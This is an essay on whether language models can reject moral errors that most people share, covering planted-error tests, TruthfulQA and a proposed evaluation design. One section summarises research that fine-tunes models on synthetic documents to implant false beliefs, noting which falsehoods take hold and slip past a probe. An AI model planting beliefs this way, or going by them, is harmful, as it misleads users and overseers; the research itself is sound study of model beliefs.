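Dale and Saad apply the problem to AI systems that learn by imitating people. If the people imitated don't respond properly to debunking arguments, the system won't learn to do so either. If developers try to choose people who do, the experts disagree and no set of examples is uncontroversial. A base model learns mostly from people who have never considered such arguments, so it faces the first difficulty.

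Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are very controversial. Clarke-Doane observes that if evolution fixed our basic moral beliefs firmly enough, we could not easily have believed otherwise, so if those beliefs are true, there was little risk of our getting them wrong. Dale and Saad also think that a powerful AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic. Staying close to the consensus might therefore be good in a model even if it isn't a sign of moral insight.

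### Judging a moral judge

A track record could help settle whether a model or a majority can be trusted on morals, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that track records are harder to check in ethics than elsewhere. As Sherman quotes her, we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", for telling who gets moral questions right. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, she compares moral experts with weather forecasters. Anyone can find out which forecaster is more reliable by going outside, but we have to use our own moral judgment to decide whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is the better moral judge, and that judgment is what we wanted help with.

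A language model's agreement with us about kindness is much weaker evidence of sound moral judgment than an alien's would be, because the model could have copied us. The blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011) considers an alien species whose moral beliefs have an unknown origin. It concludes that if the aliens turned out to be sympathetic and altruistic, we could be reasonably confident that they were on the right track, whatever had caused their beliefs. This seems sensible for aliens, since they could not have learned their views from us.

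If nobody can show that their moral judgment is better than anyone else's, perhaps everyone's should count equally. Sherman points out that we would then have to think we were probably wrong whenever a large majority disagreed with us. He also cites the philosopher David Killoren's objection that, if people in the past count too, most of our equals may have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts that the historical numbers are so clear, but it is hard to accept a principle that makes the wrongness of slavery depend on how many people opposed it.

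Several philosophers have suggested ways to improve on simply counting opinions without already knowing which moral views are correct. Nathan King argued that abolitionists could reasonably distrust their opponents because money from the slave trade was likely to distort the opponents' judgment. We know from other subjects that financial interests have this effect. McGrath accepted the point about the abolitionists but asked whether any current controversy is so clear-cut. Sherman replies that people who refuse to consider that they might be mistaken, or who resist anything new, are at a disadvantage that even they would recognise in others. The relevant majority is then the majority among people without such disadvantages, who could be a small part of the population.

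Pretraining does little of this screening, so most of the better-placed writers could disagree with the consensus in the pretraining data, and a model that simply absorbed that consensus would miss their view.

McGrath herself suggests that a person can have a partial track record in ethics. If you and I have often disagreed about moral issues and I have usually come to agree with you after reflection, I have some reason to trust you on the issues that still divide us. Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women look impressive by this standard. She considers the difference between ethics and other fields one of degree, since we do get some feedback in ethics, such as social unrest, which is some evidence of injustice. We could come to trust a model in the same way if people kept coming to accept its unpopular verdicts. We would have to rule out that it had merely persuaded them,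 which is a real concern with a system that talks to so many people.

Chappell argues in *Knowing What Matters* that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge even if nobody can show that they are more reliable than the alternatives. The same could be true of a model. But a planted-error test is supposed to give outsiders evidence about the model, so they still need a way to detect its reliability.

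### How metaethics changes the confound

Everything so far has assumed that a majority can be wrong about morals. Whether that is true depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

Moral realists hold that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. The confound is most serious on this view, because every writer in the training text could approve of an act that is wrong, and a model that followed them would be wrong too. Williams addresses the argument about moral catastrophe to realists, who are also the usual targets of evolutionary debunking.

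Constructivists hold that moral truths are the output of some procedure, such as reflection. Dale and Saad describe a simple version in which a moral claim is true if people would still accept it after reflecting with full information. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief on learning how it evolved. On this view the belief is false, even though moral truth depends on people's attitudes. A majority can still be wrong, then. The letter-opening society, for example, might approve of the practice only because husbands there have never had to imagine someone reading their own letters. The question becomes whether a model returns to what people think now or to what they would think after reflection.

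This version of the confound is somewhat easier to investigate. Researchers can't compare a verdict with a mind-independent moral fact, but they can give people more information and time to think, and see which verdicts change. This is a rough substitute for ideal reflection, since the participants would keep many of their prejudices.

If prevailing opinion determines moral truth, as some cultural relativists believe, the confound disappears. Etiquette works roughly like this. Dale and Saad note that nobody tries to debunk etiquette by tracing its origins, because our attitudes settle what counts as polite. A model that returned to the majority view of table manners would be correct. Similarly, a relativist who thinks the majority cannot be wrong about morality could accept resistance to planted errors as evidence that the model has learned the moral truth.

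The relativist still has to say whose opinion counts. The consensus in a model's pretraining data may not match the prevailing opinion of any one society. If it is permissible for a husband to open his wife's letters in one society but not in another, a model that gives the same verdict for both will be wrong about at least one.

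## What popular factual errors show, and whether it carries over to ethics

Assuming majorities don't decide what is right, researchers can separate prior-reversion from truth-tracking only by using cases where they know the majority is wrong. Few such cases in ethics are beyond dispute, but factual ones are easy to find. For example, many people wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If a model trained on their writing still gives the right answer, researchers can ask how it reached that answer.

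### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text. Pretraining rewards such answers. Other errors come from learning too little, not from popular opinion. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643).

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes.

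The best model tested in TruthfulQA gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for one person who answered 250 of them with internet access. The human figure therefore indicates what a little research can achieve. TruthfulQA doesn't measure how many people hold the misconceptions, and a falsehood can be common in text without being the majority view.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest GPT-3 model said it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. One would expect this if larger models are better at reproducing what people write.

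Lin and colleagues tested whether the wording of the questions had confused large models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Imitation is therefore more likely than confusing wording to explain most of the false answers.

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, is probably close to human level on a version with one true and one false answer per question. Even base models now seem to improve with size. But they still do substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, so much of the progress probably comes from developers training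 their assistants to be truthful.

These scores need some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-answer version. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which suggests they had not relied much on such tricks in the original. Still, *judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation, help identify the true answers in the new version too.

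### Copying the correction or working it out

A current model could reject the claim about knuckles because it has read the correction, or because it can work out the answer from what it knows about joints. Only that kind of reasoning would help much with a moral error that nobody has corrected yet.

TruthfulQA can't show whether a model that rejects a popular error worked out the truth itself or repeated a correction from its training data. Each question comes with a source that supports the true answer, such as a Wikipedia page, so a correction was almost always available on the web. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, and later models may have trained on them.

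In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed the corrections by training small models from scratch on mathematics alone. Each of the 5,000 problems in the main collection appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, and no text explained which was which. In one condition the errors were random. In the other, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same wrong rule.

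Measuring a model's preference is harder than it looks. Suppose an error can take ten forms. A model that merely matches frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution would beat any single error by ten to one. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

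A model with no preference scores 50%. With random errors, the largest of the original models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. With systematic errors, none of the original models showed a preference for the truth, and the largest scored 48.8%. The pattern held in models with up to about 3 billion parameters, which scored roughly 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with systematic ones.

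When the systematic error was more common than the truth, the models followed the majority. They preferred the error in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Similarly, when Krestnikov altered half of a set of ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris, the models did not learn to prefer the originals.

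In one exception, the 86-million-parameter model favored the truth, at 55.6%, over a systematic error that affected only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov can't explain why. These models are also tiny by current standards, and a leading model that reasons at length before answering might notice a systematic error that they absorbed. But no published test seems to have trained such a model on a popular misconception while keeping every correction out of its training text.

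If pretraining on moral text works similarly, it would filter out some scattered mistakes. It would do little about a consistent outlook in which husbands may open their wives' letters because wives owe them obedience. A model pretrained mainly on text with that outlook would already have the error before any later test.

### Training models to believe false facts

Researchers can also run the test in the other direction by training a finished model on falsehoods and checking which ones it accepts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false facts, usually one at a time. For each, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, already trained as an assistant, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

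They sorted the facts by how plausible the model would find them:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly took hold |
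| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often accepted, but fragile |

Models took on plausible falsehoods more easily than blatant ones, which needed more training documents. They usually kept the plausible falsehoods when told that they had been trained on something false, and defended them over four rounds of debate with another model. Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

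In a further experiment, the researchers took a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true facts and trained a linear classifier on its internal activity to pick out the false ones. The classifier identified most of them, but missed every false event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. The model apparently represented the most plausible falsehoods much as it represented true facts.

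Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model's prior predicts the outcome, by comparing the probabilities that the original model gave to the true and false answers in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, the prior accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor. The credibility of the documents hardly mattered. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions had about the same effect as removing all the names, whereas stating the claims more clearly and consistently helped considerably.

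In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in its instructions. After training on ten thousand facts, it treated new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. Blatant falsehoods were again among the hardest to make it defend when challenged. So were events after its training data ended, which had been the easiest to implant with documents. They think the model recognises that it could only know about such events from its instructions. Whether a model believes a claim may therefore depend on where the claim came from as well as how plausible it is.

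*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* directly tests whether a strong prior makes a belief resistant, and appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It used three of the same team's blatant falsehoods and two smaller Llama models, with a linear classifier to estimate the probability each model assigned to a statement being true. It tracked each false fact along with 20 related statements, such as "School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences" for a false report of a new dwarf planet. The related statements with the lowest starting probabilities rose the most, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between starting probability and change.

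Part of this is arithmetic, because a statement at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. The size of a change is also different from whether it reverses a verdict, as the results for the three false facts illustrate:

| False fact | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8 billion | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.80 |
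| Results in mathematics depend on location | 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3 billion | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The belief with the lowest prior rose by 0.38 and still ended below one half. A planted-error test would count this as resistance, even though training moved the belief a long way. That large shift fits the usual training penalty, which pushes hardest against confident answers, so the two studies may not conflict. But there are only six results, and the estimates are rough. For example, 68% is a doubtful estimate of the smaller model's belief that mathematics depends on geography.

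These experiments suggest that a model's prior will largely determine whether it resists a planted moral error. They don't show that resistance depends on truth, because the prior and the truth agreed for most of the facts. Events after the training data ended were an exception. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which the event never happened, was often more plausible. The model tended to favour the false versions even before the experimental training. Its original training data couldn't have shown that the events happened. A model whose training text contained only the popular side of a moral question would be in a similar position, unless it could work out the other side for itself.

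Slocum and colleagues did not implant any moral or other normative beliefs, and they list this as a limitation. Whether the results carry over to ethics depends partly on whether a model can check a moral claim against its other beliefs, as it can with a claim about gravity.

### Whether moral truths interlock

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome errors in their training text because falsehoods don't fit into the "relatively simple web of truth". In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) argues that this idea may fail in ethics.

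The truths in the web must support one another, so that a model can infer some of them from the rest. Consistency is not enough, since a collection of unrelated truths is also free of contradictions. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross. If you know that the cross is not in the top or bottom row, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it is not in the right-hand column.

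The same links can expose errors. If several witnesses agree on a false story, a detective may believe them at first, but the story will eventually conflict with the train times, the phone records or other evidence. In principle, a model could use this method to reject a falsehood that most of its training text repeats. Queloz thinks current models do so only to a limited extent, because nobody trains them for it directly.

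Value pluralists doubt that moral truths form such a web. They think there are several basic values and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. Suppose someone reads their partner's messages because they fear she is about to harm herself. Her privacy counts against reading them and her safety counts in favour. Even if safety should prevail, it doesn't follow that the belief about privacy was mistaken. Her privacy still counts, and the person may owe her an apology.

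Someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris must have made an error. But on the pluralist view of ethics, two considerations can conflict and both be genuine, so the conflict isn't a sign that a model's training text was wrong. A model that removes the conflict anyway may discard a truth. Queloz criticises methods that filter moral requirements for consistency on these grounds, and the same worry might apply to Internal Coherence Maximization, which favours labels that a model can predict from each other.

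A utilitarian would reject the pluralist premise. If everything that matters comes down to well-being, moral truths are connected through it, and a model could in principle use some moral verdicts to correct others. Kantians also deny that duties ultimately conflict. Queloz concludes that models lose the help of interlocking truths only to the extent that the pluralists are right.

Even a pluralist can accept that some moral truths are connected. Most people who condemn opening a housemate's bank letters without permission do so because the letters are private. If there is no relevant difference between a housemate and a wife, they should also condemn husbands who open their wives' letters. A model that applied this popular principle consistently could discover that it is a popular error to excuse those husbands. The dispute is then about how many moral errors can be found this way. An error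 about how much weight to give privacy against safety may be harder to correct, because people who disagree about that may agree on everything else.

Krestnikov's results suggest another problem for the contrast between facts and ethics. Mathematical truths are as closely connected as any, yet small models trained on a consistent mathematical error usually failed to reject it. Connections between truths help a model only if it uses them. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, that the difficulty comes from how current AI systems are built, since nothing in a neural network's design guarantees that it will recombine what it knows systematically. If so, a better design might help in ethics as well. However, their case depends partly on failures in older models, and those failures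 can't establish a permanent limit.

Queloz's argument implies that popular moral errors should be harder for models to reject than popular factual ones. A fair comparison would match the errors for how strongly the base model favours them, since otherwise a difference in priors could explain the result. It would also have to exclude factual errors whose corrections appeared in the model's training data.

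### Trusting methods that work elsewhere

Carl Shulman's proposal, as Bentham's Bulldog reports it, is to trust the AIs on ethics that reason best on checkable questions, which could come from mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The AIs would follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to general principles. They might also differ in how strongly they prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data more closely.

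The argument is that good reasoning is probably much the same in different subjects. Humans provide some support for this. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for philosophical knowledge, but the general reasoning ability it gave us seems to have led to some. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

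Popular factual errors would help us choose between the constitutions. An AI that simply adopted the most common opinion would do badly on questions that most people get wrong. These questions would need to have no published corrections, or the AI could succeed by copying the corrections. Forecasting questions are suitable because nobody has written down the outcomes yet.

Queloz's pluralism gives a concrete reason why the methods that do best on checkable questions might be wrong for ethics. In physics, it usually helps to look for one simple theory and treat every conflict as evidence of a mistake. If moral values really conflict, an AI selected for this habit would impose a false unity on them, and the proposal would favour the wrong constitution.

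Methods may not transfer even between checkable subjects. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports such a gap, although scientific forecasting is much closer to scientific reasoning than ethics is.

Success on checkable questions also can't rule out an AI that treats ethics differently. Suppose one AI reasons carefully about everything, while another reasons carefully about facts but adopts the prevailing view on moral questions. They would get identical scores in mathematics, science and forecasting, so selecting on those scores could not separate them. Pretraining makes this split quite natural, even though a single general method might seem more likely. A model can learn popular moral opinions during pretraining, before anyone rewards it for careful reasoning.

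Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about bad starting intuitions by suggesting that superintelligent AIs might have better ones than ours, because they would presumably lack common human biases such as neglecting the scale of a problem. This may help with some moral errors, but approval of husbands opening letters doesn't obviously come from neglecting scale. Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and finds this reassuring because it would let them recognise that pointless pain is bad. They could pick up popular moral errors the same way.

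Shulman's proposal suggests that the models with the best records on checkable questions should also be the best at rejecting popular moral errors. If Queloz is right, those records should be a much poorer guide to which models reject moral errors, particularly errors about how to weigh one value against another. If models simply return to the consensus on moral questions, a better factual record should make no difference.

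## Planting moral errors that most people share

In an ordinary planted-error test, the mistaken moral labels contradict the popular verdict. To find out whether models reject popular moral errors, researchers would have to include mistaken labels that agree with the popular verdict and correct labels that contradict it. This design is still only a proposal.

### Four combinations of label and consensus

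A label can be right or wrong, and so can the pretraining consensus about the same act. That makes four combinations, for which the explanations predict different results:

| Label | Consensus | Name | Label imitation | Prior-reversion | Truth-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Ordinary correct label | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wrong | Right | Ordinary planted error | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
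| Right | Wrong | Unpopular truth | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Wrong | Wrong | Popular error | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

For a model pretrained on text from the society where husbands open their wives' letters, the label "wrong" on that practice is an unpopular truth, and "not wrong" is a popular error. Randomly flipping labels in a dataset like ETHICS produces almost entirely popular truths and unpopular errors, for which prior-reversion and truth-tracking make the same predictions.

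Suppose that prior-reversion and truth-tracking start out equally likely, and that the model would reject a popular error with probability 0.1 under prior-reversion and 0.8 under truth-tracking. These numbers are invented. If the model rejects the error, the odds are 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1, in favour of truth-tracking. If it accepts the error, the odds are 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, in favour of prior-reversion.

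An unpopular truth is just as informative as a popular error, because the same probabilities apply with the two explanations swapped. Rejecting it favours prior-reversion by 8 to 1, and accepting it favours truth-tracking by 4.5 to 1. Unpopular truths also help identify a model that has merely learned to distrust its labels, because it would reject them as well as popular errors. A model that imitates its labels would accept unpopular truths, so researchers also need to check whether the model rejects popular errors.

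The figure of 0.8 may be too high. When researchers plant a popular error, pretraining and fine-tuning both favour the mistaken verdict, so even a model with some grasp of what makes the act wrong might accept that verdict. If rejection were only 30% likely under truth-tracking and 10% likely under prior-reversion, a rejection would still favour truth-tracking by 3 to 1. An acceptance would be weak evidence because the test is so hard, and would favour prior-reversion by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Researchers could make the test fairer by letting the model reason before it answers.

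Researchers also have to check the base model's verdicts against surveys or counts of the pretraining text, because a base model that gave correct verdicts even where most people are wrong would make some unpopular truths look popular.

### Filling whole topics

To exclude within-set correction, researchers should give every case on a topic, such as husbands opening letters, the same mistaken label. The topic should have only about eight cases, because a large one could override any opinion the model has, as fifty planted labels did in the toy model. Researchers should also fill a topic of the same size with ordinary errors, such as eight cases of snooping labelled "not wrong". If the model accepts those labels too, its acceptance of popular errors is little evidence about truth-tracking, since the labels may have been strong enough to override any prior view.

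It's also unclear where a topic ends. Correct labels on cases about housemates' letters could influence the model's verdict on wives' letters, because the same principle covers both. Researchers could repeat the test without these related cases to see whether the model still rejects the mistaken labels.

### Who says the majority is wrong?

Researchers can use majority opinion to identify ordinary moral errors, but not errors that most people share, because in those cases the majority is wrong by definition. If they use their own moral views instead, the test measures whether the model agrees with them, and a critic who shares the popular view will count every "rejected error" as a mistake by the model.

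This circularity is a problem for moral evaluation in general. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with some reference standard. They argue that no such standard is possible outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would rather check whether a model is reasonable, which includes staying within an acceptable range of verdicts and treating similar cases alike. Only 10 of the papers checked whether verdicts were reasonable, and 28 checked consistency.

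*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes "an acute bootstrapping problem" in using one language model to judge another's moral competence. It therefore sets correctness aside and tests whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case when irrelevant details change. This is a sensible way to find unstable models, but a model that had thoroughly absorbed a popular error would pass the test because it would make the error consistently.

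Researchers could use moral errors that most people shared in the past, since calling them errors is less controversial today, but that requires models trained on old text. To use errors that most people share now, they have to find items where something besides their own opinion counts against the majority view.

### Views that conflict with their holders' principles

One possible way to find a moral error that most people share is to look for contradictions in majority judgments. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, is a popular candidate. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, the average wrongness rating for injuring someone was 20.0 when the injury resulted from an action and 11.8 when it resulted from an omission. The gap was smaller for littering, which was rated 12.1 as an action and 9.8 as an omission.

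Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used 218 pairs of scenarios to test eight models for the same bias. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and to "Will you stop your friend?" leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other. Depending on the model, the answer was "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family.

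If all that matters is what happens to the deer, at least one of the two refusals is a mistake. But the pair doesn't show which one, and Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. A researcher who wants to label one half "wrong" still needs an argument about whether the deer should die.

Omission bias is widely shared, but calling it an error means taking a side in ethics. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can defend both refusals. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* similarly argues that rule-based and outcome-based moralities defend different values and that psychologists can't decide between them. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, by contrast, treats omission bias as a distortion, citing parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children even though the disease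 carries a much greater expected harm than the vaccine.

Verdicts that flip with the wording are harder to defend. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. You can't consistently answer "no" both to whether you would leave the call to help and to whether you would stay on it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models leaned towards "no" however the question was put. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 across the four models. The inconsistency that people do share is open to dispute, and this clearer one isn't much use as a popular error because people hardly make it.

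Better items may lie in between. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* reports that most people think luck shouldn't affect how much we blame someone, yet let it affect their own judgments. They blame a careless driver who happens to hit a child more than one who was equally careless and got home safely, which is a mistake by their own principle. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that people and language models also share a bias against driverless cars, which both tend to blame more.

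Researchers could avoid the circularity by planting both halves of an inconsistent pair and testing whether the model makes them consistent, without deciding in advance which half is mistaken. However, this would measure only consistency. A model that chose its two verdicts at random would pass half the time, and one that always abandoned the better half would pass every time.

### Views that rest on a factual mistake

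Many people believe that it's dangerous to wake a sleepwalker, and they may well condemn the narrator of "I woke my brother when I found him sleepwalking in the kitchen." If the belief is false, the reason for condemning the narrator disappears. Researchers can check whether the verdict rests on the belief by correcting the belief and asking again. If most people then switch to "not wrong", the original verdict was mistaken by their own standards, so researchers can identify the error without settling a moral dispute.

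These items have the best answer key, but rejecting the planted errors requires the least moral insight. A model could do so by combining the medical fact with the popular principle that we shouldn't endanger people. The correction could also have been in its training data.

Success on such items might not carry over to errors about values, either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often answered rationally. On tasks about preferences, models answered more like people as they grew larger or more advanced. The experiments did not test ethics, but if moral verdicts follow the same pattern, more advanced models will reject popular verdicts based on false beliefs but keep those based on shared values.

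### Views that many philosophers reject

Most people buy meat and eggs from farms where animals live in poor conditions, and many moral philosophers think this is seriously wrong. A researcher could defer to the philosophers and count the popular view as an error.

The philosophers' case often depends on trusting a general theory over common intuitions. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene write that utilitarianism, the view that we should improve the lives of all sentient beings as much as possible, is appealing in the abstract but has counter-intuitive implications, and that the fault could lie with the theory or with our intuitions. Whether someone calls the popular view of farming an error therefore depends on which of the two they trust.

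When people who have thought hard about a moral question tend to reject the popular answer, that is some evidence against it. The evidence would be weaker if people who already cared about animals were more likely to specialise in animal ethics. Test items based on expert disagreement with the public are also the easiest for a model to pass by copying, because philosophers publish their arguments. A model evidently doesn't need to be very capable to predict what philosophers would say. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, where models wrote rubrics for moral analyses, even models with 3 to 8 billion parameters covered 81–86% of the considerations in philosophers' own rubrics.

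### One item from start to finish

The strongest items will draw on more than one of these sources. One example is "I bought bacon from a farm that keeps its pigs in crates too small to turn round in, because it was cheaper." Many philosophers would condemn this, and accepting it may also conflict with what most people think about how dogs should be treated.

1. Write a counterpart that changes only the disputed feature: "I bought a puppy from a breeder who keeps dogs in crates too small to turn round in, because it was cheaper."
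2. Measure the consensus. Suppose 75% of survey respondents call the bacon purchase "not wrong" and 90% call the puppy purchase "wrong". The researchers also count verdicts in the pretraining text. If the text leans the other way, "not wrong" isn't a popular error for this model, and they drop the item.
3. Make the case for the answer key. Suppose most respondents agree that it's wrong to pay for severe animal suffering to save a little money, and that pigs suffer in crates as much as dogs do. Their two verdicts then seem to conflict. They could restore consistency by accepting the puppy purchase, or deny the conflict because people have special duties to dogs. By labelling the bacon purchase "wrong", the researchers assume that these replies fail, and they should publish that assumption before they see any results.
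4. Fill the topic. The researchers write twelve cases about buying from farms that mistreat animals, eight for training and four for testing. One copy of the base model learns from the eight cases labelled "not wrong" (the popular error), another from the same cases labelled "wrong" (the unpopular truth), and a third never sees them. Every copy also gets eight mislabelled snooping cases for comparison, and correct labels on unrelated topics. The puppy case stays out of training.
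5. Put the four test cases to each copy in several wordings, and compare the verdicts.

The copy that never saw the topic shows what the model would say without either set of labels. For the other two, the results could come out in four ways:

| Verdict after "not wrong" labels | Verdict after "wrong" labels | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | Wrong | Label imitation or within-set correction |
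| Not wrong | Not wrong | Prior-reversion |
| Wrong | Wrong | Truth-tracking, or a remaining rival |
| Wrong | Not wrong | Distrust of labels |

The researchers need the answer key only to interpret the two middle rows. Someone who thinks buying the bacon is fine can accept the same data and say the model in the second row gives the right verdict.

Wording can strongly affect models' answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' verdicts. According to UAB Reporter, models have also given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

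Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers a way to separate a model's opinion from its habits of answering. Adapted to the bacon case, let $p_+$ be the probability that the model condemns the purchase when condemning it takes a "yes" ("Is this wrong?"), and $p_-$ the probability when it takes a "no" ("Is this acceptable?"). Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-,$$

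where $z$ estimates the model's opinion, from −1 to 1, and $b$ its pull towards "yes". If $p_+$ is 0.5 and $p_-$ is 0.9, $z$ is 0.4 and $b$ is −0.4. The model mildly condemns the purchase, but a researcher who asked only whether it was acceptable would see condemnation 90% of the time.

Reversing the question isn't always enough. Across ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials, Huang found some bias in the form of the answer in every configuration. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off looked nearly unbiased on reversed yes–no questions, but with neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42, where the maximum is 1). Letting models answer in free text and having another model record the decision worked well. Two different recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

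The test should also include both popular errors that are too permissive and popular errors that are too strict. If all of them were too permissive, like the bacon verdict, a model that had become stricter in general would seem to recognize every error. The sleepwalking case would help because the popular mistake there is to condemn.

### What could still explain a rejection

If the model calls the bacon purchase "wrong" whichever labels it learned from, it can't be simply imitating the labels or simply reverting to majority opinion. But there would still be at least four possible explanations other than truth-tracking.

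Values added after pretraining are the easiest to exclude, because researchers can use a base model. They should do so, because further training can evidently create moral leanings that the base model lacked. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in Cheung and colleagues' last experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no", while the version with only pretraining did neither. Running the bacon test on both versions would show whether the rejection appears only in the assistant. Recent web pages contain a lot of chatbot output, so a base model trained on older text would exclude these added values more reliably.

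The model's answers might instead reflect the views of an expert minority in its training text. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, suggests that a base model starts out as a blend of billions of possible personas, and that later training makes one of them dominant. Fine-tuning on carefully labelled moral cases could bring out a persona something like an ethicist, including an ethicist's opinions about pigs. Researchers could check this with cases where a well-published minority is probably mistaken. For example, a few philosophers argue that it's wrong to have children. If the model also labels "My wife and I had a baby because we wanted a family" as wrong, its answers may simply follow published dissenters. Defenders of that view would dispute the answer key. Researchers could avoid this dispute by using cases about technology too new to have attracted any experts.

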